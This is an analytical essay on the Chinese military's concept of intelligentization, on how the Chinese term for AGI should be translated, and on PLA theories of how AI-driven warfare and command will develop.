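# Artificial general intelligence and intelligentization in Chinese military thought

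## What is intelligentization, and which texts speak for the Chinese military?

Intelligentization (智能化, *zhinenghua*) is the Chinese People's Liberation Army's (PLA) term for building artificial intelligence (AI) into its weapons, command, logistics and organisation. The PLA, China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. In Chinese military writing, intelligentization is the third stage of modernization, after mechanization (engines, armour, aircraft) and informatization (computers and the networks that join them). Theorists expect a new form of war, intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), once AI is central to both sides' forces.

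Intelligentization covers more than AI. Joel Wuthnow, who studies the PLA at the US National Defense University, also includes robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and unmanned systems in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021). But intelligentization does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An army could intelligentize thoroughly with narrow systems, each good at one job. A Chinese official who promises intelligentization has therefore promised nothing about AGI. Working out where AGI fits in requires looking at each text's exact wording and its writer's standing.

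### One air-defence battery, three stages

The Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's think tank, set out a short theory behind the scheme in the 2013 edition of its textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. It held that war draws on materials, energy and information. Iida writes in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) that the academy used this theory to distinguish mechanized from informatized warfare. In mechanized warfare, an army wins by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatized warfare, information becomes critical. An army uses it to make its services fight together efficiently, and can paralyse the enemy's chain of command by non-physical means such as cyberattacks.

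An imaginary air-defence battery guarding an airfield can illustrate the PLA's stages of development. At the mechanized stage, the battery has a radar, launchers on trucks and a crew. An operator sees a blip, plots its course and reports it by radio, and the commander orders the crew to fire. The crew can detect only targets within range of its own radar. The army improves the battery by buying more missiles or longer-ranged ones.

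Informatization puts the same battery on a network. Distant radars, early-warning aircraft and satellites feed a shared picture of the sky, so the crew can fire at a target that their own radar has never detected, or pass it to a neighbouring unit with a better shot. The commander still decides, but now uses information that computers have put on a screen. The network also becomes a target, because an enemy who jams it can blind the battery without hitting a launcher.

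Then sixty drones and a dozen missiles arrive together from several directions, some of them decoys. No crew can sort them in the seconds available. In an intelligentized battery, software classifies the objects, predicts where each is heading, assigns interceptors and, if the commander has allowed it, launches them. Chinese officers have argued in print for allowing such launches. Yuan Yun and two co-authors from the AMS, whose 2019 article Iida summarises, wanted AI systems to hold command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, because people react too slowly. They wanted a person to command directly in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complex environments. For larger operations, they would give AI only part of the authority, and they would leave decisions such as when to start or end a war to people.

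Some general military terms also apply to the battery. The sequence of steps it carries out, from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, is a *kill chain*. The *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea of the American fighter pilot John Boyd, describes the same work as a race in which the side that completes the cycle faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. An officer who must approve each launch before the battery can fire is *in the loop*. An officer who watches while the battery fires, and can stop it, is *on the loop*. If nobody plays any part once the system is running, people are *out of the loop*.

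None of this requires AGI. The battery's software needs to be very fast and very good at a single task. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore summarise reports, answer questions and write code. That breadth brings it closer to the idea of AGI than a target classifier is, and it would be better suited to the headquarters than to the launcher.

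Chinese writers disagree about how sharply intelligentization departs from informatization. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University compare the change to the arrival of gunpowder and of the steam engine. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, sees intelligentization as a continuation and development of informatization. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the army's infantry college, call it the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, argues that the new warfare must be informatized warfare at a higher level because AI is an information technology, but that AI could still prove as revolutionary as nuclear weapons, depending on how far the technology advances. Iida considers Li Dapeng's middle view the closest to common ground.

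The dispute has some bearing on AGI. If intelligentization is mostly better informatization, the PLA achieves it through data, sensors and networks, and general intelligence hardly matters. Li Dapeng thinks the outcome depends on how capable AI becomes, so his theory at least has room for AGI.

### How the word entered official language

The Chinese government described weapons as "intelligent" before intelligentization became a programme. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*, China's 2015 defence white paper described a worldwide trend towards long-range, precise, stealthy, unmanned and "intelligent" weapons. At that point the word described equipment, and the PLA was still preparing for an informatized war.

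Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017 made intelligentization an instruction. The bilingual text hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, includes the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, literally "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". It is one clause in a long sentence on readiness, between the use of military strength and joint operations. The official English is the clumsier "speed up development of intelligent military", and informatization is translated as "IT application", so neither technical term appears in the English version. In the same section, Xi set 2020 as the date for basically achieving mechanization, so he was calling for the third stage, intelligentization, before the PLA had finished the first.

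Two years later the government admitted as much in a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but conceded that the PLA had yet to complete mechanization, urgently needed better informatization and lagged far behind the leading militaries. NIDS, the Japanese defence research institute where Iida works, took the "horizon" clause at the time as a hint of a new form of war. In 2015 Chinese officials had made a claim about weapons, and now they were making one about war itself. But the white paper still described war as moving towards the informatized form, with the intelligentized form only coming into view.

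The PLA's National Defense University brought the term into officer education with its August 2020 revision of *Science of Military Strategy*. The AMS publishes a separate book under the same title. Wuthnow compared the university's new text with its 2017 version. The editors explain in a postscript that they revised the book partly because the form of war was shifting from informatization to intelligentization. Most of the chapters on the individual services now make intelligentization a requirement for new capabilities. The chapter on war planning is more cautious. It still covers "informationized local wars", whose "intelligentized features" it describes as steadily more apparent.

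That caution matters because some readers have overstated the book's claims. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes the 2020 edition as raising intelligentized warfare to the dominant paradigm of future conflict. The postscript lends this some support, but the passages that Wuthnow quotes from the body of the book better fit a transition, in which the book adds intelligent features to a kind of war that already had a name.

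By the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, intelligentization had equal standing with mechanization and informatization. Xi called for the integrated development of all three, told the PLA to study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare", and asked for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The official translators had by then adopted "informatization", but they translated intelligentization as "the application of smart technologies", so the English still obscures the parallel between the Chinese terms.

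The latest wording adds the idea of a system. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature took up in March 2026, refers to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to an "intelligentized military system", both new to five-year plans under Xi, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. Xi used nearly the same phrase before the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on 30 July 2026, when he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and for the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", in the English of Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

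Over nine years, intelligentization rose from a single clause to one of the three named strands of modernization, and then to a system that the PLA is to build. The military sections of the 2017 and 2022 Congress reports do not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or mention AGI. The white paper names AI in a list with quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. The dates that Chinese leaders have set, for 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century, apply to military modernization as a whole. In July, Xi said little more about the pace of intelligentization than "gradually."

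### Which texts carry authority

Most of what foreign readers know about this subject comes from open Chinese publications, which vary greatly in authority. Xi's statements bind every officer in the PLA, while an article in an engineering journal may express only its author's views. The table lists sources roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
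|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and Party decisions | Priorities, and the vocabulary that everyone below must use | How units will fight, or with what |
| Defence white papers | The position that the government wants foreigners to hear | Plans that it would rather keep quiet |
| CMC strategic guidelines and operational regulations | How the PLA has told its forces to fight | Very little to outsiders, who cannot read them |
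| Textbooks of the National Defense University and the AMS | What senior officers learn, and how the thinking changes between editions | That commanders have orders to act on it |
| *PLA Daily* theory pages | Which arguments the military allows in public | Which argument has won |
| Technical journals | Which problems researchers are working on | That the PLA has adopted a solution |

In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee approved a proposal for the new five-year plan, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as "highly authoritative". The legislature then had to turn it into the detailed plan. When a phrase such as "intelligentized military system" appears in a document of that rank, ministries and military services have to act on it. How they should act remains open, because documents at this level are long lists of priorities, and a phrase of a few words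 can cover anything from a logistics database to a swarm of armed drones. Xi's remarks to the Politburo also reached the public as a news agency's summary, which conveys the message well but reveals little of the discussion behind it.

White papers are hard to take at face value because they are written partly for foreign readers. The State Council Information Office wrote in the preface to the 2019 white paper that it wanted to help the international community understand China's defence, and much of the text argues that China's intentions are peaceful. The admissions of weakness deserve a little more trust than the rest, since a government gains less by making them, but they can still help a country that wants its neighbours to worry less.

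Doctrine in the strict sense means the instructions that commanders must follow when they plan and fight. For the PLA, these are the military strategic guidelines, which the CMC revises from time to time and has not made public in recent years, and the operational regulations beneath them. In November 2020, for instance, the CMC issued a new outline for joint operations, which outsiders cannot read. Such documents probably govern an officer's work more directly than any white paper does. A rule on when the battery's software may fire without human approval would belong in one of them, but outsiders cannot check whether China has written one. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, calls the Chinese military opaque about its AI strategy and intentions, and uses the PLA's internal debate as evidence instead. Most foreign scholars do the same because they have no better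 source.

The textbooks come closest to filling the gap. The National Defense University trains commanders from senior colonel upwards, and a lieutenant general led the team that drafted the 2020 edition of its textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*. Wuthnow thinks it likely that the authors had seen classified material, including the strategic guidelines, and based some of their judgements on it. But he calls the book doctrinal teaching material, not "doctrine" per se. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, on the page for its translation, *2020 Science of Military Strategy*, calls the book a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. Wuthnow's description is safer, because a textbook is for teaching officers how to think about war in general, and much of this one is abstract enough to apply to any army. When Wuthnow wrote, the companion volume on campaigns,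 which covers how a large operation would run, was still in its 2006 edition.

*PLA Daily* (解放军报) is the CMC's official newspaper, and much of what foreigners quote about AI and war comes from its theory pages. *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (roughly, "intelligent technology helps put military theory to use"), published on 17 November 2026, opens in a typical way, by describing intelligent technology entering every area of national defence and reshaping the inner workings of war. Editors would be unlikely to print this if the leadership objected to it. But the newspaper also publishes conflicting views, so not everything in it can be PLA doctrine. In January 2019, Li Minghai of the National Defense University wrote that with further advances AI might come to make strategic decisions with no human involvement. In April 2019, the newspaper carried the article by Yuan Yun and colleagues, who insisted that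 people must keep the final say over strategy however good AI becomes.

A line that the paper repeats for years is much better evidence of an institutional view than any single essay. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, treats one such line, on the place of human commanders, as a promise from the military itself.

Technical journals rank lowest in the table for authority, though they are often the most specific. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. They found concrete aims: to strengthen kill chains by building AI into each link, combining information from different domains, getting multiple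 AI agents to work together and moving data better. Logistics also came up often. They also found a growing recognition that integration will be hard and may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. An analyst can infer something about where effort is going from a hundred articles that lean the same way, but not from one. To show that a unit has the equipment, the analyst needs other evidence, such as procurement notices, exercises or photographs.

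The ranking helps in judging claims about AGI. In the same article on the 2020 textbook, Mayer writes that AGI "is framed as an extension of intelligentization, not as an ethical dilemma". Mayer's source for this sentence is a 2024 journal article by Guo Ya-nan, not the textbook, but a reader could easily take it for the view of the National Defense University.

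## Does the Chinese term for AGI mean artificial general intelligence?

Mayer's sentence about AGI is in English, but its source is a Chinese-language article, and the usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Translators disagree about what that term means. 人工智能 is the ordinary word for AI, and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". The full term can therefore mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which does many jobs rather than one, as chatbots already do. If Guo Ya-nan meant the latter, then calling AGI an extension of intelligentization amounts to saying that the PLA will use more versatile software.

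### The case for "general-purpose AI"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, pointed out the ambiguity in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a paper on the supposed AI race between the United States and China. In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke use "AGI" to mean human-level AI and argue that China does not appear to be racing towards it. By that definition, an official who promotes general-purpose AI is not pursuing AGI, whichever Chinese term the official uses.

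Much of the evidence for this reading concerns an April 2023 sentence in which the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, an issue of the newsletter ChinaTalk, said this appeared to be the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, thinks the Politburo meant something milder. Chan cites a follow-up article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which contrasts general AI with specialised AI (专用人工智能), which can complete only specific tasks. According to the article, general AI can take in text, images and speech, combine them and apply what it has learned to a new task.

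That article supports Chan less than Chan suggests. It also gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI, and describes general AI as drawing inferences the way a person does. The example would fit a chatbot that handles pictures and sound, but Chinese writers also use the label for AGI. The newspaper's writer may have seen no need to choose between the two meanings. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, another state newspaper, *Economic Daily*, defined the Politburo's term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The definition doesn't specify how much of each quality a system needs.

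Local government documents fit Chan's reading better. The city of Beijing issued measures in 2023 to promote 通用人工智能, and Chan finds that they hardly differ from ordinary AI policy, since they support computing power, data, models and applications. That December, Inner Mongolia held a 通用人工智能 "innovation application competition" that drew more than 120 enterprises, and Anhui province helped host another with over 300 project teams. Companies cannot compete to apply a technology that nobody has built, so in these titles the term almost certainly means general-purpose AI.

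### The case for "AGI"

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the ambiguity is a distraction. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they trace "AGI" and 通用人工智能 to the same circle of researchers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and a colleague, Pei Wang, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted he preferred Wang's word order, with "general" in front, but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

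*From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey in a Chinese automation journal, also gives the English in brackets after the Chinese term, as "Artificial general intelligence, AGI". The University of Hong Kong's interpreting glossary, in its entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, pairs the English with a variant form of the same Chinese term.

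But Hannas, Chang and colleagues had earlier rejected "AGI" in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) as too ambiguous and too closely tied to human intelligence, and wrote "general AI" instead. They thought the Chinese word order avoided the problem, possibly unintentionally. In Chinese, "general" describes the AI, so the phrase need only mean AI of a more general kind, whereas in English it describes the intelligence, which invites comparison with a person's. In the hundreds of documents they examined for that report, the Chinese term covered AI that might fall short of, match or exceed human ability.

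Both statements can be true. Writers may use two labels interchangeably and be vague with both, and a provincial official who uses the phrase twenty years after Wang need not mean what Wang meant. The English term is also imprecise. One of the Hong Kong glossary's examples is a February 2026 news report about academics who argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. Hannas and Chang are convincing that "AGI" is a legitimate translation, but they have not shown that a Chinese document containing the term sets human-level ability as its goal.

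CSET's translators still follow the 2022 report. They translated the term as "general purpose AI" in Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an article based on an interview with the scientist who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. A translator's note explains that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. This may be right as a general rule, but it fits Zhu poorly, because his definition of AGI relies on human cognition more than most do. He wants a system that can complete unlimited tasks, identify for itself what needs doing and make decisions based on its own values, and he has introduced a test for it inspired by developmental tests for infants.

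The term is unclear in the original Chinese, not just in translation. Yan Hongxiu, writing in Chinese, distinguishes two senses of 通 ("general") in the term, "not confined to a particular field" and "similar to human intelligence". Liu Yongmou complains that Chinese technical writing has no consistent definition of 通用人工智能 and no agreed way to measure it.

### One phrase in the 2017 plan

The longest-running dispute concerns the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. It includes the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Matthew Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", and argues that it helped to make generalizable intelligence a core research target. Chan, the sceptic,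 uses a stronger translation, "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", but dismisses the phrase as a passing mention. On this phrase, the two disagree mainly about how much a few words in a long plan matter.

The plan's references to general AI support only limited conclusions. Its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), cover swarm intelligence, brain-inspired intelligence, autonomous systems and the size of the industry, which was to pass 1 trillion yuan in its core sectors by 2030, but they do not include general AI. In the Chinese text, "general" could also describe either the AI or the mathematical models.

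Johnson also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, though, generalization ordinarily means performing well on data that a system did not see in training, and even a program that only recognises aircraft needs to do that. Johnson weakens the argument later in the same article by writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use 通用人工智能 by name, although the Chinese phrase that Johnson quotes contains exactly those characters. The plan shows that officials listed some form of general AI as a subject for theoretical research in 2017, but not that they had a goal of building AGI.

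### Strong AI, superintelligence and large models

Chinese writers have other terms, and a reader can often use them to work out which meaning of 通用人工智能 a passage needs.

"Strong AI" (强人工智能) usually has the more ambitious meaning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use it as the Chinese term for AGI in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They count the uncontrollability of a machine's autonomous consciousness among the dangers, which would not apply to a general-purpose office assistant.

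The meaning of AGI is clearer when a source also describes "superintelligence" (超级人工智能) as a later stage, because AGI then has to mean something close to human ability. For example, in 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and superintelligence as a later stage that surpasses people and improves itself.

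"Large model" (大模型) refers to large language models and similar systems, which already exist, and the term does not imply human-level ability. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told officials to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) with industry-specific ones. Johnson concluded that AGI had become a basic part of national industrial strategy. But the ministry's phrase shares only the word 通用 with the term for AGI, and the ministry used that word to distinguish these models from industry-specific ones.

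### How to read a single passage

Four questions help to settle what a passage means, though none is decisive alone.

- **Does the writer use the English acronym?** Chinese writers who put "AGI" in Latin letters have usually borrowed the English idea with it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, used the acronym in 2024 when naming AGI as the company's destination. There are exceptions. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, an article in a Chinese computing journal, recommends developing "data centre AGI" in parallel with specialised AI, which sounds more like large models on servers than a machine with human abilities.
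- **Does the passage state human-level ability?** This is the best evidence, because it supplies the part of the definition that the Chinese term leaves out.
- **Does it contrast the term with specialised AI?** If so, the writer is thinking about breadth, and "general-purpose AI" becomes more likely. AGI is not specialised either, so the contrast only tips the balance.
- **Are adoption targets attached?** Planners cannot sensibly set a date for most of the economy to adopt a machine that does not exist. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) has targets of 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and they make sense only for technology that is available or nearly so.

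A page that *PLA Daily* printed on 21 January 2025 shows how to apply these questions. Most of it is an essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. The editor's note above the essay describes AGI as a higher level of intelligence than AI, on a par with that of humans. The essay gives the Chinese term in full at first use, with the acronym beside it, and then uses "AGI" throughout. It contains no adoption targets. Rong and Hu also ask whether people could still supervise an AGI that had surpassed them, which would be an odd question to ask about general-purpose software. The term in this essay should plainly be translated as "artificial general intelligence".

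Rong and Hu mean AGI in the ambitious sense, but they are not consistent about which machines qualify. They call large language models "a representative form of AGI", although they earlier treat large models as a sign of an AGI still to come.

The editor's afterword, by Ye Chaoyang, is harder to translate. Ye returns to 通用人工智能, without the acronym, in a sentence about AI developing from weak to strong and from specialised to general. The sentence contrasts the term with specialised AI and does not mention human-level ability, so on this evidence alone the best translation would be "general-purpose AI". Ye also lists "strong" and "general" as the ends of two separate scales, whereas *People's Daily* had treated them as synonyms. But readers of that page had just seen AGI defined as equal to human intelligence, and Ye goes on to ask where AGI is heading. "General AI", with the Chinese in brackets,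 is the safest translation because it allows either meaning.

### What a translator's choice does to an estimate

The 15th Five-Year Plan of 2026 includes the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"), which many foreign readers will see only in translation. It follows a list of technologies to encourage, including AI agents and swarm intelligence. An online forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* described the clause as a commitment to the most important invention in history. If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI" instead, the clause becomes routine support for more versatile models. None of the four questions settles which reading is right, because the clause has no acronym, no mention of human ability, no contrast with specialised AI and no target. "Explore" perhaps suggests something that China does not yet have,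 but it could as easily refer to finding the best way to develop an existing industry.

CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* has "General Purpose AI" in its title but opens with China's public claim to be building "artificial general intelligence". The title alone gives a much more modest impression of Chinese intentions than the first sentence does.

These translation choices affect the conclusion when analysts count references to AGI as evidence of strategy. Johnson lists many official AGI initiatives, but the application competitions and the ministry's general large models don't belong on the list under their likelier translations. Zhu's institute does, because Zhu means something close to AGI. Chan drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same record and told a US House committee in April that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). Some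 of the disagreement is not about translation. Johnson sees a tacit endorsement of AGI in the official summary of an April 2025 Politburo session on AI, but Helen Toner of CSET notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the summary mentions neither general-purpose AI nor AGI.

Translating the term the same way in every military text can mislead readers. If an analyst always writes "AGI", an article about better software for logistics staff may seem to describe plans for human-level machines. Always writing "general-purpose AI" would obscure the subject of Rong and Hu's essay, which is whether a machine as intelligent as a person would change war.

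## How do Chinese military theorists expect intelligentized warfare to develop?

Rong and Hu ask how a machine as intelligent as a person would change war. Most of the Chinese theorists whom foreign scholars have studied begin more modestly, with the speed of computers. They expect AI to shorten the time between detecting something and deciding what to do about it. Once both armies have AI, a headquarters that must approve every action becomes the slowest part of its force, so commanders write rules in advance and let units act on them. Machines can follow these rules at the front, where people would die or react too late, and the people move to the rear. Each side then depends on how well its officers and software assess the situation, so each tries to disrupt the enemy's judgement as well as destroy its weapons.

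### The battlefield singularity

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania (2017) argued that the match had strongly impressed the PLA's leadership. Influential strategists took it as proof that a machine could handle the kind of complex planning that war requires. Within weeks, researchers from the AMS and two PLA universities held a workshop on what the result meant for command.

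That same month, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article containing the idea that gave Kania's report its title. In Kania's summary, some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), when combat between machines becomes too fast for the human mind to keep up. Commanders would then stop taking part in each decision but keep ultimate authority, a role known as being "on the loop". Machines would do most of the fighting, while people handled planning and administration.

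The word "singularity" here can be mistaken for a reference to AGI. In writing about AI, "the singularity" usually means the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. The battlefield singularity concerns only the speed of combat, and a machine can outpace people at one narrow task without having general intelligence. Ship-borne missile defences, for example, were already highly automated when Kania wrote. Kania states in a footnote that "AI" in her report means narrow AI.

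A contributor to *PLA Daily* wrote in May 2021 that a full OODA cycle took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. Decision times fell a very long way before AI had much to do with it, so these figures are weaker evidence about AI than they look. Better networks and precision weapons probably explain most of the early fall, and the near-simultaneous strikes in 2020 came from putting the camera and the missile on the same aircraft.

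The idea of a battlefield singularity is now mainly of historical interest. Kania (2017) attributed it only to "certain PLA thinkers" and found that the PLA had no agreed theory of AI in war. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2019) pointed to a seemingly authoritative *PLA Daily* commentary from October 2018, whose title called human-machine cooperation the typical style of intelligentized operations. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's 2017 report, still expects a battlefield singularity, but in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put it decades away.

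### Command, machines and minds

Iida's survey of the PLA debate covers roughly 2017 to 2020. The writers in it already had most of the theory of intelligentized warfare before ChatGPT and its rivals existed.

Xu Chunlei and colleagues wrote that the computer in informatized warfare is an external tool that collects and passes on information, while in intelligentized warfare it becomes a "command brain" (指挥大脑) that works through each decision with the commander. Dong Jianmin concluded that the vertical chain from high command down to units in the field would no longer work, because people cannot absorb the volume of rapidly changing information, so decisions that rely on them alone arrive too late.

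Li Fenglei, of a state-owned missile and aerospace company, predicted "machine-led warfare", in which people would withdraw from the front and keep control of strategy and campaigns, while unmanned systems carried out the tactics. Theorists were particularly interested in swarms of small drones. Lan Shunzheng, of the Yuanwang think tank, expected cheap manufacturing to allow swarms of hundreds or thousands. Such a swarm can keep operating after losing many drones, and its drones can do different jobs, such as scouting, jamming and attacking. The defender may also have to use expensive weapons against cheap targets.

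These ideas have since reached ordinary sailors. After Xi called in 2022 for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces, the newspaper *People's Navy* ran a series explaining intelligentized warfare to naval personnel. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), an American translation of an article from that series, sets out the advantages of unmanned forces.

The theorists also expected fighting to spread to what they call the cognitive domain. Li Yi described a contest in which each side tries to weaken the enemy commanders' ability to decide and will to resist, while protecting its own. Armies have always tried to deceive enemy commanders, and they could plausibly extend this to feeding false data to the software those commanders rely on. Dong went much further and wanted to control the enemy's thoughts and consciousness, partly through "computer encoding", though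 Iida's survey contains no evidence that anyone knows how to do this.

A more recent article, by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng in *PLA Daily* on 24 November 2026, shows how the thinking about judgement has developed. They write that commanders in earlier wars had to piece together too little information, like a jigsaw with parts missing, whereas an intelligentized force has too much and needs software to strip out the noise. They also advise commanders to stop looking for the best plan, because it keeps changing as the battle does. Software should list the options with their current odds and costs, and the commander should choose one that is good enough and easy to adapt. Soldiers, drones and command posts become "nodes" that observe and judge without waiting for orders. If the enemy destroys the headquarters, the remaining nodes can keep a basic version of this process going.

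### Three changes and three stages

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng gave the fullest recent account of how an army would move to intelligentized warfare in *PLA Daily* on 12 November 2026. They write about the "combat system" (作战体系), meaning a force's sensors, command posts, weapons and support together. Theirs is a theory article and does not commit anyone to a programme.

Sheng, Liang and Song describe three changes in how such a system works, one of which concerns where strength comes from. Armies used to enter a war with more or less fixed capabilities, so the balance was largely settled before the fighting began. They think no initial advantage will last, because software can improve during the war by learning from combat data. The side that learns faster pulls further ahead the longer the war goes on. They want the PLA to connect "offline evolution" in peacetime, through exercises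 and simulation, to "online evolution" in combat.

Theorists also expect command to shift from central control to rules. They argue that orders passed down through layers of headquarters are too slow, so commanders should focus on designing rules of engagement, limits of authority and methods of coordination. Large numbers of "micro-decision centres" can then sense, decide and act in parallel. The theorists expect coordinated behaviour, or "order within disorder", to emerge from this.

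That fits awkwardly with the PLA's habits. Kania described a command culture that keeps authority at the top, and in which senior officers have used modern communications to bypass intermediate headquarters and direct small units themselves. Kania thought leaders who distrust their subordinates might prefer to rely on AI, or might be just as unwilling to hand decisions to a machine. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* offers some support for the first possibility, reporting that Chinese theorists expect human-machine collaboration to improve centralized decision-making. Delegation by rule may be the easiest kind for such an army to accept, because the centre writes the rules that the drones follow.

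The remaining change is in how people and machines divide the work. The theorists expect machines to take on sensing, data processing and dangerous missions, while people concentrate on strategic judgement, managing risk and ethical choices. They expect people to move from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"), and write that the system may eventually operate without human involvement ("out of the loop"). They also describe the future human role as "rule designer and final arbiter". That is hard to reconcile with people being out of the loop, because they could write the rules beforehand and judge the results afterwards, but could not decide whether a strike should go ahead.

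The article then divides the process into stages:

- **Enabling** (赋能增效). The army adds AI to existing tasks and leaves its structure alone. It gathers data, tests the technology and learns how far to trust it. Eventually the old structure prevents the AI from delivering further gains.
- **Restructuring** (体系重构). Once the army uses enough AI, it reorganises around it, with fewer layers of command, mixed groupings from different domains and partial autonomy. This removes the earlier obstacle, but what the force needs to do still exceeds what it can deliver.
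- **Autonomous evolution** (自主演进). The system senses, decides, coordinates and improves itself. The authors describe a continuing struggle to balance autonomy against control, and insist that this stage means more than removing people. The more the algorithms dominate, the more they want people to constrain and supervise them.

In this scheme, the enabling and restructuring stages each end in a contradiction (矛盾), a Marxist term for the internal tension that drives a thing to change. Marxist reasoning of this kind is common in this literature. According to Iida's survey, Li Minghai derived each era's form of war from its method of production, and an October 2026 article in *PLA Daily* opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that military technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. This reasoning makes the scheme seem more inevitable than the evidence supports.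 The contradiction that ends the enabling stage is specific and believable, but the one that ends the restructuring stage, between required capability and actual output, could describe any army at any time.

Sheng, Liang and Song give no dates and do not say how much AI would trigger restructuring or which stage the PLA is in. Other evidence suggests that much PLA thinking about command still concerns the enabling stage. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, described PLA articles in which AI estimates a commander's chances of success and suggests changes to risky actions. Some of the PLA writers thought current AI could help draft, simulate and improve plans but could not fully replace people.

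Some equipment may be further along. Defense One (2025), an American defence publication, reported on an Intelligent Precision Strike System from the Chinese arms maker Norinco, which combines intelligence from several sources, and linked it to a PLA effort to build "dynamic kill networks". In these networks, any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, whereas a kill chain has fixed links. The system would belong to the restructuring stage if it worked as described, though an army can buy such equipment well before it changes who is allowed to make decisions.

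### A drone swarm at each stage

Swarms are a good test of the scheme because the PLA has pursued them for years. Kania cites a state television report on 67 fixed-wing drones that flew as a group in 2016, though this is a much smaller achievement than fighting as a group. She also cites a swarm competition that the air force's equipment department announced in 2017.

Suppose a commander sends forty drones to find and destroy missile launchers hidden in a range of hills. In the enabling stage, the only new element is software that flags possible launchers in the video. Pilots still fly the drones, and an officer approves every strike. If each drone flags one object every ten minutes, the officer receives 240 requests an hour but can handle only 60 at a minute each. Software that spots more objects only makes the queue longer. The commander could add more officers, but they would have to agree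 on where to send each drone. Sheng, Liang and Song expect this contradiction, in which the organisation cannot keep up with its AI.

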